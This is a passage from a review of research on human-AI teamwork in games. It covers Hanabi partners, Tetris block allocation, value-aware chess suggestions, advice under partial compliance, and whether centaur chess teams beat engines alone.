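After the game, players rated their trust in the AI on a scale from 0 to 6. The 13 who won gave it 3.36 on average, and the eight who lost or drew gave it 2.44. With so few players, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.117). Winners also rated the team's cohesion higher, at 2.82 against 1.94. This was the only significant difference among the four ratings (p = 0.025), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests.

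Even a reliable difference would have two possible explanations. Winning may make people think better of their partner, or the partner may have happened to play well in their game, which both helped them win and made them trust it more.

### Hints as indirect suggestions in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, two partners take separate turns. Each holds five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's cards but not their own, and they depend on each other for information. Together they build five piles, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for every card they place, up to 25.

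On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. Giving a hint uses up one of eight tokens and identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Players recover a token by discarding a card or successfully playing a 5. The game ends early if they play three cards that do not fit on any pile.

Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and your partner's only red card is a 3. You cannot tell your partner to play it, but you can use a hint token to point out that it is red. The hint literally conveys only the card's colour, but your partner may wonder why you chose that card now, conclude that it is the red 3, and play it. The hint works as a suggestion only if your partner makes this inference.

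AI agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves can develop private meanings for hints. For example, some use a colour hint to mean that the partner should discard the fifth card. A person given a red hint might play the red card instead.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 29 people played three games with each of two AI partners. SmartBot follows rules a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for scoring well. Its designers used a training method intended to keep it from giving moves private meanings, so that it could play with strangers. Participants did not know which partner they had.

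Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted and understood it more, and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of the maximum. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

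Some participants found Other-Play frustrating. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," after it had failed to act on several hints. Some reported little mental effort because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

Experienced Hanabi players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose moves they cannot interpret. Before a game, Hanabi players also commonly agree on what hints mean, and afterwards they review their play, but they could do neither with Other-Play.

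### Whether people dislike learned partners in general

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight partners with 241 people, because an experiment with one learned partner and one rule-based partner cannot show whether people dislike learned partners in general. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, which starts from what the cards and hints literally reveal instead of from private conventions. People can therefore like a learned partner more than a rule-based one, provided its training produces moves they can follow.

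The score a person achieved with a partner only weakly predicted how they rated that partner. When an agent that moved at random is excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Avoidable mistakes seem to have mattered too. Participants could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that followed a card the AI had played, 43% were for a card that the AI had enough information to rule out as unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that a partner's rating falls nine points on a 35-point scale for each additional percentage point of moves in which it discards a card despite having enough information to tell that the card is playable. That estimate goes beyond the data, because the agents that did not move at random made this mistake in at most about 0.5% of their moves when playing with other AIs. Over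 that range, the predicted drop is four or five points.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, added human partners to the comparison. Ninety-four students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. They then rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. Human partners averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4.

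The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, so it was likely to play badly with anyone else. Just before rating each partner, participants also found out whether it was a person or an AI. That knowledge could explain the small gap between the person and the rule-based agent, but not the much larger gap between the two agents.

### Partners that leave room to contribute

Hanabi players have to understand their partner's hints, but even in games without hints, an AI can be an unpopular partner if it takes the best opportunities for itself. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which a person and an AI chase moving targets around a circular area. Each target is worth up to 15 points and disappears when either player catches it. The team aims to collect as many points as possible.

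The 287 participants each tried two of five AI partners. They played once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15, and after each pair of rounds they chose the partner they preferred. All five partners used the same method to plan routes through up to three targets, but differed in how they took the person into account.

| Partner | How it played | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
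|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Took no account of what the person was chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left alone any target the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stayed in the half of the area without the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused to match the person's reaction time | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

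The Ignorant partner scored the most points itself but was by far the least popular. People scored least when they played with it, partly because it took targets they were already chasing. Its teams had the highest total when there were few targets, but they were only slightly ahead of teams with the Omit partner, and they did no better than those teams when there were many targets. Teams therefore lost few or no points when the partner left a person's targets alone.

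The Bottom-Feeder was popular when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones to the person. It was much less popular when there were many targets, because no one needed to collect the worst ones. People seem to have noticed whether a partner's considerate play helped the team.

To find out what influenced these choices, Mayer and colleagues modelled the odds of preferring partner X to partner Y:

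log(chance of choosing X / chance of choosing Y) = b₀ + b₁(X₁ − Y₁) + b₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

Each bracket is the difference between the two partners in one respect, such as their scores, and each b is the weight of that difference. The constant b₀ allows for a general preference for whichever partner came first. Neither the person's score nor the AI's had a clear effect, but people tended to reject partners whose scores were very different from their own. They minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also tended to reject partners that took targets they were chasing.

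Mayer and colleagues conclude that people prefer partners that let them make a meaningful contribution. The success of the Omit partner supports this, but an equal contribution was not all that people wanted. The researchers slowed the Delay partner to bring its score closer to the person's, yet among people who compared it with Omit, 77% preferred Omit when there were few targets and 65% did when there were many. Only about 29 people compared each pair of partners. Agreement with the statement "I contributed more to the team's performance" did not clearly predict people's choices, although someone can value contributing without wanting to contribute more than the AI.

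Scores, stolen targets and other measures of play predicted the preferred partner in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Participants' ratings of their partners predicted it in more than 80%. The higher figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants gave the ratings immediately before they chose, and asking which partner was more fun is close to asking which one they preferred.

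Many people preferred an AI that left more of the play to them, similar to the chip-trading game, where the Advisor was more popular than the Delegate.

### Letting a machine allot the turns

An AI can also decide how much each person plays without making any moves itself. In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this with 116 pairs of people who played Tetris together. In Tetris, players stack falling blocks and try to leave no gaps. Only one player could control each block, and an allocator announced who would get the next one. In some pairs each player received half the blocks, while in others one randomly chosen player received 90%.

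The researchers told some pairs that the allocator was another person and others that it was an AI, but it was always the same algorithm.

| | Players with 10% of the blocks | Players with 50% | Players with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share they thought they had | 23.5% | 55% | 70.2% |
| Fairness of the division (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Closeness to the other player (1 to 7) | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |
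| Closeness to the allocator (1 to 7) | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |

Players who received few blocks considered the division less fair and felt more distant from both the allocator and the other player, who had no influence over the division. Players who received nearly all the blocks rated the division about as fair as those who received half did. Whether the allocator was supposedly a person or an AI made no difference to these fairness ratings.

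Unequal pairs averaged 896 points, compared with 548 for equal pairs. The favoured players were not necessarily better at Tetris, since the researchers chose them at random. Claure and colleagues suggest that two players who share the blocks equally may follow conflicting strategies, for example if one clears single lines while the other saves up several to clear at once. A player with 90% of the blocks can mostly follow one plan.

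The advantage is less certain for pairs who thought the allocator was an AI. Among them, unequal pairs scored about 194 points more, but with a standard error of 175, the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the overall advantage came from pairs who thought the allocator was a person. The algorithm doesn't explain why, since it was the same for everyone.

In practice, an allocator would probably favour the better player rather than choose at random. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) describes an algorithm that does this in an earlier version of the Tetris game. It learns from the players' results which one is stronger and gives that player more of the blocks, but it guarantees the weaker player a minimum share, which the researchers set at 25%, 33% or 50%.

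According to the summary in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), the guarantee hardly changes the proven limit on how many points the algorithm can lose while learning who plays better. In an online experiment with 290 people, the fairness of the division significantly affected how much participants trusted the system that made it.

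## Which move to suggest, and when

Anyone who accepts a single suggestion has to continue from the position it creates, just as hand-and-brain players have to continue from the position their partner leaves them in. Suppose an engine recommends giving up a rook for an attack that wins only if the player finds the next five moves. A player with an 80% chance of finding each one will complete the attack about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and will otherwise be a rook down. A quieter move may be worse in theory but bring this player better results.

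### What a move is worth to a particular player

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Saumik Narayanan and colleagues turn this idea into a method for choosing suggestions. An engine such as Stockfish rates a move by what would follow if both sides played almost perfectly. Their method rates it by the result the player can expect after making the move and continuing without help. It has four steps:

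1. Predict how the player moves. The researchers took an existing chess network and trained it further on 256 million positions from fast games on Lichess, spread evenly over ratings from 400 to 2800. Given a position and a rating, it estimates how likely a player of that rating is to make each legal move.
2. Estimate V(s), the player's expected result from position s when continuing alone. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.
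3. For each legal move a, estimate Q(s, a), the expected result if the player makes that move and then continues alone.
4. Calculate the gain from suggesting the move, Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move:

V(s) = Σ P(a | s) × Q(s, a).

A perfect player always chooses the move with the highest Q, so V equals that Q and no suggestion can help. Ordinary players often choose a move that gives them worse results than another move would. The largest Δ in a position measures how much a suggestion could improve on their usual choice.

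In an invented example, a player has an expected result of V = 0.55 and the assistant is considering two moves.

| | Result with perfect play afterwards | Result if this player continues alone | Gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's move | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Simpler move | 0.70 | 0.62 | +0.07 |

When suggesting the engine's best move would lower a player's expected result, the assistant should suggest a simpler move.

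The gain of 0.07 is an average over the moves the player might have made without help. Suppose the player would have found the simpler move half the time and otherwise made moves worth 0.48 on average. Then V = 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.55. The suggestion gains nothing when the player would have found the simpler move anyway, and 0.14 on average when they would not.

### Choosing the moment

If the assistant may step in only once, it should do so in the position that offers the largest Δ. This rule is exact if the estimates are right, because the player continues alone afterwards, as Q assumes. But it requires knowing which positions will arise. In a live game, an assistant that estimates a gain of 0.07 on move 12 has to decide whether to take it or wait for a bigger one, which is an optimal stopping problem. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish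 limited to 1500 Elo play each other. White's average score rose from 0.51 to 0.71 with one well-timed move from the full-strength engine and to 0.82 with two, while one at a random moment made almost no difference.

When the assistant may step in several times, Narayanan and colleagues give it a budget B, the largest share of the player's moves that it may replace on average. They limit its help because frequent interventions can demand attention and reduce the player's control. The assistant steps in whenever the largest Δ exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer interventions. With B = 0.05, it would replace about two of a player's 40 moves in a game.

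When the assistant can intervene several times, the rule is only approximate, because Q assumes that the player will get no more help. Suppose that, with probability p, perfect play takes over for the rest of the game after the suggested move. In the example above, the engine's move would then be worth 0.50 + 0.40p and the simpler move 0.62 + 0.08p, so the engine's move becomes the better suggestion once p exceeds 0.375. Real help would come one move at a time, but the more of it a player can expect, the less reason there is to avoid difficult positions. An exact calculation is hard because the value of each suggestion depends on later ones that the assistant has not yet chosen.

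### Results in simulated games

Narayanan and colleagues first tested single interventions in 500,000 positions from Lichess games, 100,000 at each of five ratings. In each position they tried the move the person had played, Stockfish's move, and the value-aware move (the one with the highest Q). Their network then played both sides from the resulting position, 64 times for each move.

The value-aware move won most often at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 2% for players rated 800 but only about 0.3% for those rated 2400. The theory predicts this, since stronger players are better at following up the engine's moves.

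However, the same network chose the value-aware moves and played the rest of the game. The simulation therefore shows that the method works if people play as the network predicts, but not whether they do.

The researchers then simulated whole games with different budgets. For players rated 800, value-aware suggestions beat Stockfish's at budgets of up to 50% of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, they did so only up to about 5%, and Stockfish's were better above that. Narayanan and colleagues write that their method keeps its advantage even at a budget of 50%, but among the ratings they describe, this is true only of the weakest players.

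Narayanan and colleagues also looked at the positions in which the assistant intervened when its budget was about 5%. For players rated 800, a weak enemy king was 19 percentage points more common in these positions than in others. For players rated 2400, it was not among the ten features that differed most. They suggest that weak players need help to finish an attack, while strong players can deliver checkmate themselves.

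### Testing the moves on real players

The human study involved 20 chess players and 600 games. Seven players were rated 800 to 1600, six were rated 1600 to 2000, and seven were rated 2000 to 2400. The researchers converted ratings from different websites and game speeds to a common scale.

An advantage of 0.3% to 2.5% would have taken tens of thousands of games to detect. Narayanan and colleagues therefore picked 100 positions, 20 at each of the five ratings, where their model predicted that the value-aware move would do at least 20% better than both Stockfish's move and typical human play. Each player played ten games after a value-aware move, ten after Stockfish's and ten after the original human move, all against the network set to the position's rating.

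| Players' rating | Value-aware move compared with Stockfish's |
|---|---|
| 800–1600 | Significantly better, by more than 35% at the lowest level |
| 1600–2000 | Significantly better |
| 2000–2400 | No clear difference |

In both groups below 2000, the value-aware move also did significantly better than the original human move.

These results are good evidence that the engine's best move can be bad advice for weaker players. They do not show how much a typical player would gain over a whole game, because the researchers chose positions with large expected differences.

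The model also mispredicted the size of the effect. It had predicted a gap of at least 20% at every rating, but weak players did worse than expected after Stockfish's moves and strong players did better. The way the researchers selected positions may explain why strong players showed no effect. If the average gap at 2400 is about 0.3%, a predicted gap of 20% is very unusual, and some of the positions they picked may have been ones where the prediction was wrong.

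The researchers also made the suggested move before handing over the board, so the study did not test whether players would accept such advice. Players might accept a simple move more easily than a strange engine move, but a player who checked the simple move with Stockfish would find that it was not the best.

### Strong partners for weak players

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, an earlier study of AI partners by Karim Hamade and colleagues, started from the similar idea that a much weaker player should be able to take over from a strong one at any point in the game and continue successfully. The researchers wanted agents that still played well but avoided moves that would leave a weaker partner lost.

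They tested this in hand-and-brain chess, with the strong partner always naming the piece, and in a "tag team" game, where a coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it and the partners may not consult each other. In the main tests, the weak partner was Maia, set to imitate players rated 1100, who are stronger than only about 20% of Lichess players. The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source engine playing at about 3050 Elo.

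Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela:

- Tree looks ahead using only Maia's predictions, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
- Expector considers who might make the next two moves and chooses what gives its team the best average chance of winning. In hand-and-brain chess, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each piece.
- Attuned is a version of Leela with extra training on games that Leela and Maia played as a team.

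Each new agent teamed up with one Maia against a team of Leela and another Maia. The table gives the new agent's team's share of the points, and the last column shows how the agent did against Leela in ordinary chess. In the Maia row, a second Maia took the strong partner's place.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
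| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents did better than Leela as partners, although Leela almost always beat them in ordinary chess. Being weak or similar to Maia was not enough to make an agent a good partner, since Maia itself did badly in the strong partner's role.

In the tag team games, Expector's own moves lowered its team's winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But Expector's weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. Expector thus gave up 0.21 points on its own moves and gained four times as much, 0.84 points, on its partner's.

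Part of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version of Expector designed only to make the opposing Maia make mistakes scored 62.5%, while one designed only to help its partner scored 57.0%. Value-aware suggestions may also benefit from traps, because the model they are based on assumes the opponent will make mistakes typical of the player's own rating. A suggestion that is good against such an opponent may be worse against a stronger one.

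The agents did worse with partners they were not designed for. In tag team games with a Maia set to 1900, the Expector designed for the 1100 version scored only 53.0%, and the Tree designed for that version scored 41.5%. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, Expector and Attuned both scored 44.0%. A partner's style therefore matters as well as its strength, and methods that describe a person only by a rating leave style out.

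Hamade and colleagues tried Expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players rated between 1400 and 1900. Although Expector predicted each model's moves using a general Maia model of similar strength, its team beat Leela's with 18 of the 23. But all the weaker partners in the study were programs, and the researchers left tests with people to future work.

### Tips in a kitchen game

An assistant can also suggest a rule for the player to use throughout a game. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) tested this with a game in which the player manages a kitchen. A chef, a sous-chef and a server have to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef is good at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, and the server is the opposite. Players often have to choose between giving a worker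 a job they are bad at and leaving them idle until a better one comes up.

Each tip had the form "if this situation arises, take this action". To find the most useful one, the researchers recorded people playing without help and scored every possible tip:

score of a tip = average over the recorded games of Σ Q*(sₜ, aₜ),

where aₜ is the tip's action in situations where the tip applies and the player's own action in all others. Q* is the best total result the player could still achieve after that action. A tip scores highly if it corrects frequent and costly mistakes.

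Unlike Narayanan's Q, Q* assumes perfect play after each action. Narayanan and colleagues object that this ignores how people will actually play afterwards. The formula also uses situations from games played without the tip, although following a tip can lead to situations that didn't occur in those games.

The kitchen game shows why the objection matters and how repeated play can reduce the problem. In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff and then four rounds without the chef. The researchers gave each player one of three tips, or no tip, for the last four rounds.

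| Source of the tip | Tip | Speed in the final round | Players who found the fastest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' algorithm | The server should cook twice | Fastest, averaging 37.1 steps | 19% |
| Earlier players | The server should cook once | Faster than without a tip | Under 1% |
| A simpler algorithm that copied common actions from perfect play | The sous-chef should plate twice | Slower than without a tip | Under 1% |
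| No tip | | | Under 1% |

The fastest solution takes 34 steps and includes both algorithms' tips, yet the tip about plating made players slower. Plating happens too late in the game for players to change the plan, and the tip gave them no hint about cooking, where the delays occurred. Players who knew that the server should cook twice often worked out that this left the sous-chef free to plate. The value of a correct tip therefore depended on whether players could infer the rest of the plan from it.

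The algorithm's tips also helped in the easier version, where 1,317 people played three rounds with a full staff. Those who were told that the chef should never plate averaged 22.5 steps in the final round, and 35% of them reached the minimum of 20, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

Many players were reluctant to let the server cook because they had just learned in the first two rounds that the server cooked slowly. In an earlier version of the study, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), some players said they ignored the tip until they got into trouble, then tried it. The share of players who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds.

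More players followed the tip chosen by earlier players, which was to let the server cook once, than followed the algorithm's tip. But players who saw no tip let the server cook once about as often, so much of this apparent compliance was agreement rather than reliance. The algorithm's tip could change play more because it recommended something players were unlikely to try by themselves.

Bastani and colleagues then tested whether encouraging people to follow the algorithm's tip would improve their play. In a study of 1,496 new participants, they paid some people to follow it during the first two rounds without the chef. This raised compliance in the last round by 18%, after the payments had stopped. These players finished that round just 0.4 steps faster than players who had only seen the tip, a barely significant difference (p = 0.03, one-sided). Telling people that high-performing players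 had followed the tip also raised compliance but did not clearly make them faster, with or without payment. Some players may have let the server cook twice without understanding how to organise the other jobs around it.

### Advice that players follow only some of the time

Narayanan's method assumes that the player accepts the suggested move, and the kitchen algorithm chooses the tip that would help most if players followed it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies what to recommend when players follow only some of the advice. It assumes that at each decision a person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise acts out of habit.

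One of their examples shows how a good plan can become dangerous when a player follows only half of it. A player's usual route is worth 0.50. The adviser recommends another route worth 0.55, which passes through an unfamiliar position where the player's habit is to make a terrible move. A player who takes the new route but ignores the next piece of advice ends up with −0.45. The expected result is therefore

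θ² × 0.55 + θ(1 − θ) × (−0.45) + (1 − θ) × 0.50.

With θ = 0.5, this is about 0.28, much worse than the 0.50 the player would get without advice. The recommended route is better than no advice only if the player follows more than 95% of the recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of compliance between 0 and 1, there are problems in which ignoring partial compliance causes an arbitrarily large loss.

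Their solution is to calculate the value of each piece of advice as

value of suggesting a = θ × (value of a) + (1 − θ) × (value of the player's usual action).

The values on the right include the effects of later advice, which the player will also follow with probability θ. Standard methods can do this calculation for the whole game. If the model is right, the resulting advice never makes the player worse off on average than having no adviser, because the adviser can always recommend what the player would have done anyway.

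This calculation also accounts for future help, which Narayanan and colleagues leave out of their approximation for several interventions. But it assumes that the adviser recommends a move at every decision, so it does not show when to step in if the number of interventions is limited.

Partial compliance does not always change the best advice. If a decision does not affect later situations, the adviser should recommend the best action, however often the player follows advice. A single quiz answer comes close to this case, but a chess move usually affects the positions that follow.

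In a simulation of a machine that wears out, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that the loss from ignoring partial compliance depended on the operator's habits. If the operator normally never repaired the machine, the standard advice did up to 13.34% worse than advice that took compliance into account. The two did equally well once the operator followed at least 88% of the advice. If the operator already repaired the machine when it broke down, the loss was at most about 4%. Designing an adviser therefore requires knowing both how often players ignore it and what they do instead.

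Grand-Clément and Pauphilet did not test their method on people, and in their basic model every piece of advice is equally likely to be accepted. But the kitchen players were more willing to follow tips that matched their intuition, and they followed the counterintuitive tip more readily as they gained experience. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe extensions in which compliance varies with the situation and the advice. They also show that if θ is only the lowest level of compliance the adviser can expect, the advice calculated for θ still gives the best guaranteed result. An adviser could therefore start with a cautious estimate of a new player's compliance and recommend more ambitious plans as the player begins to follow more of its advice.

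## Whether the pair plays better than its stronger member

Well-chosen suggestions can improve a weak player's results, but the player would usually score higher by letting the engine make every move. When the engine is the stronger player, the pair shows synergy only if it does better than the engine alone. Chess players have been trying to achieve this since the late 1990s.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

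After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov proposed what he called advanced chess, also known as centaur chess, in which both players may consult an engine during the game. He hoped to combine human strategy with the machine's accurate calculation. In June 1998, he played six such games against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and they tied 3–3.

Freestyle chess removed most of the remaining limits. Entrants could consult any people, programs and databases, and an engine could also play alone. Eight large freestyle tournaments took place online between 2005 and 2008. Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery won the first, surprising many who had expected a grandmaster to win.

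Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that human–machine teams consistently took first place in these tournaments, although engines were already stronger than any human. The second tournament may have been an exception, because the winning entry was built around the chess machine Hydra and it is unclear how much its human operators contributed.

The quality of the moves is less clear evidence than the list of winners. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's choice most often, but slightly less than their proportional share of the top places for making the smallest errors.

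Neither measure is conclusive. A team that consulted several engines and played the move most of them preferred would tend to match another engine too, even if its human members contributed no chess ideas. On the other hand, many of the best engine performances came from games with more thinking time than the freestyle teams had.

Individual games show more clearly how a human could help. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion of correspondence chess, describes one in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead. But the resulting endgame was a draw because his opponent could block the dark squares, and the engines did not search far enough ahead to detect this. Edwards was a far weaker calculator than the engines, but he knew how to recognise this weakness and found a rook move that led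 to a different endgame, which he won.

Such weaknesses became rarer as engines improved. In 2017, an engine called Zor won a large freestyle tournament on the website Infinity Chess, and the best centaur came third. One tournament does not prove that humans had stopped helping, but it was no longer safe to assume that a centaur would win.

### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Its world championship finals therefore show how skilled people play when they have plenty of time to work with strong engines. The figures up to the 32nd final come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), and those for the 33rd come from the federation's records, as given in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

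| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |

Even these figures overstate how competitive the recent finals were. In the 32nd, the player who finished last lost 13 games, and only four other games had a winner. Edwards took the title with two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of former champion Aleksandr Dronov during the tournament. The ten players who gained those wins had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title.

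The 34th final began in December 2024. According to Tani's 2026 report of the same name, 54% of its games had finished, and all were draws. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. He helped organise a trial of a scoring system that gives more points to the player with more material at the end of a drawn game.

Edwards blames neural-network engines for making wins so rare. In one game from the 32nd final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn. He believed he could force it further, but not within 50 moves, after which a game ends if there has been no capture or pawn move. He tried another plan and drew.

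A high draw rate does not directly show that the humans contribute nothing, because both sides have human help, and the contributions of two equally useful humans could cancel out. But if the engines defend well enough to draw on their own, even the best human idea may not change the result unless the opponent makes a mistake.

### Chess skill and skill with engines

Freestyle tournaments also raised the question of whether a good chess player is automatically good at working with an engine. To investigate this, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed the same 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. In conventional games they played without help. In centaur games they could consult an engine at any time. In engine games the program chose every move, but the players had selected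 and adjusted it and prepared its databases beforehand.

| Format | Games drawn | What predicted the result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 39% | A higher chess rating brought more wins and fewer losses |
| Centaur | 54% | A better record in centaur chess brought more wins |
| Engine | 77% | A better record in engine chess brought fewer losses |

In conventional chess, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur chess, the same rating difference had no clear effect on the chance of winning, but it lowered the chance of losing by roughly two percentage points. The engine's rating had no clear effect in either centaur or engine games, probably because almost everyone could get one of the best engines.

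A player's record with engines did matter. Krakowski and colleagues scored players on their previous results in each format, similar to an Elo rating in ordinary chess. Players whose score was higher by a typical amount were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and 8.4 points less likely to lose an engine game. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 122 games.

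These results suggest that working with engines is largely a separate skill, though they don't show what it consists of. It might include choosing an engine that exploits the opponent's weaknesses, or knowing when to distrust its evaluation. Krakowski and colleagues could not find any source that explained exactly how people add value in engine chess. Some players may also have had faster computers, which the main analysis did not account for.

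The researchers also report that chess skill was unrelated to skill in centaur chess, and perhaps negatively related to skill in engine chess (p = 0.063). This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the statistical model compared players with themselves at other times. It therefore tests whether people became better centaurs as their chess rating rose, not whether strong chess players make better centaurs than weak ones.

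The results also do not mean that chess knowledge is unnecessary. The players had an average rating of just over 1800, a good club standard, and a beginner might have done much worse. The study compared centaurs with other centaurs, so it cannot show whether they would have beaten their engines playing alone.

### Two programs and a manager

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested that comparison with a simulated team of Maia, set to imitate a human rated 1900, and Leela, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. If both engines proposed the same move, the team played it; otherwise, a "manager" had to choose one of their two moves.

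The manager stands for one part of what a human centaur does, which is deciding whose judgement to trust in a given position. The researchers tried several:

- A coin flip.
- Stockfish, which evaluated both proposed moves and chose the one it preferred.
- A neural network trained for the job. It saw the position but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which kinds of position suited each partner.
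- An "oracle", which simulated how the game would continue after each move and chose the move with the better result.

To train the network, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played the game out from each proposed move and recorded the results. They then trained a new version of the manager on these results and repeated the process.

The first test used a weak version of Leela that played about as well as Maia. Each team played 1,000 games against another version of Stockfish.

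| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| The team, with Stockfish at its weakest setting as manager | 0.478 |
| The team, with Stockfish at its best setting for the role | 0.501 |
| The team, with the trained network as manager | 0.544 |
| The team, with the oracle as manager | 0.799 |

Choosing between Maia's and Leela's moves by coin flip produced a score between those of the two players, so mixing their moves was not enough to improve on the better one. When the trained network chose instead, the team scored 0.144 higher than Maia alone, or about 100 rating points by the Elo formula. Leela was the weaker player overall, but it helped because the network had learned where Leela's moves were likely to be better than Maia's.

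Stockfish was a surprisingly poor manager. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself, yet it never raised the team above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if a player of its own strength would continue the game. The same problem makes an engine's best move bad advice for a weak player. The Stockfish teams are also a questionable example of synergy, since replacing both members with a manager that plays far better would work better still. The trained network's gain is more convincing because the network could not play chess.

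The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three increasingly strong versions, each facing a stronger opponent. When the gap between Maia and Leela was smallest, the trained network still produced a significant gain over Leela alone, and Stockfish produced a larger one. At the two wider gaps, neither manager improved on Leela, and only the oracle did so at every level.

Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that even a much weaker partner has a lot to contribute if the manager can find its best moves. The oracle's results probably exaggerate this potential. The oracle had access to the opponent's replies in advance, so it could choose a move that happened to beat that opponent even if it was not the better move. Every disagreement also gave it a second chance at a good result, and it would have had the same advantage with two equally strong programs that had no complementary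 strengths. Testing the same oracle with two similar programs would have shown how much of the gain came from foresight alone.

No humans played in these experiments. Maia predicts more than half of human moves correctly, but unlike freestyle players, it cannot explain an idea or investigate a position with its partner. The trained manager had also learned from thousands of positions involving the same two partners and the same opponent, a record that a person starting to use a new engine does not have.

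### What a weaker partner needs to contribute

The pair can beat its stronger member only if two conditions hold. The weaker member must sometimes be right where the stronger one is wrong, and whoever chooses between them must recognise enough of those cases. For decisions that are simply right or wrong,

synergy = h × c − f × d,

where

- c is the share of cases in which only the weaker member is right,
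- d is the share in which only the stronger member is right,
- h is how often the chooser sides with the weaker member when it alone is right,
- f is how often the chooser sides with the weaker member when the stronger one alone is right.

The choice between the two members makes no difference when both are right or both are wrong. Synergy is therefore positive when h/f is greater than d/c.

In the earlier example of 100 chess positions, only the player was right in 10 and only the AI was right in 30, so h/f had to exceed three for the pair to beat the AI. The player kept 60% of their right first choices but refused 40% of the AI's right suggestions, so h/f was only 1.5 and the pair did not beat the AI.

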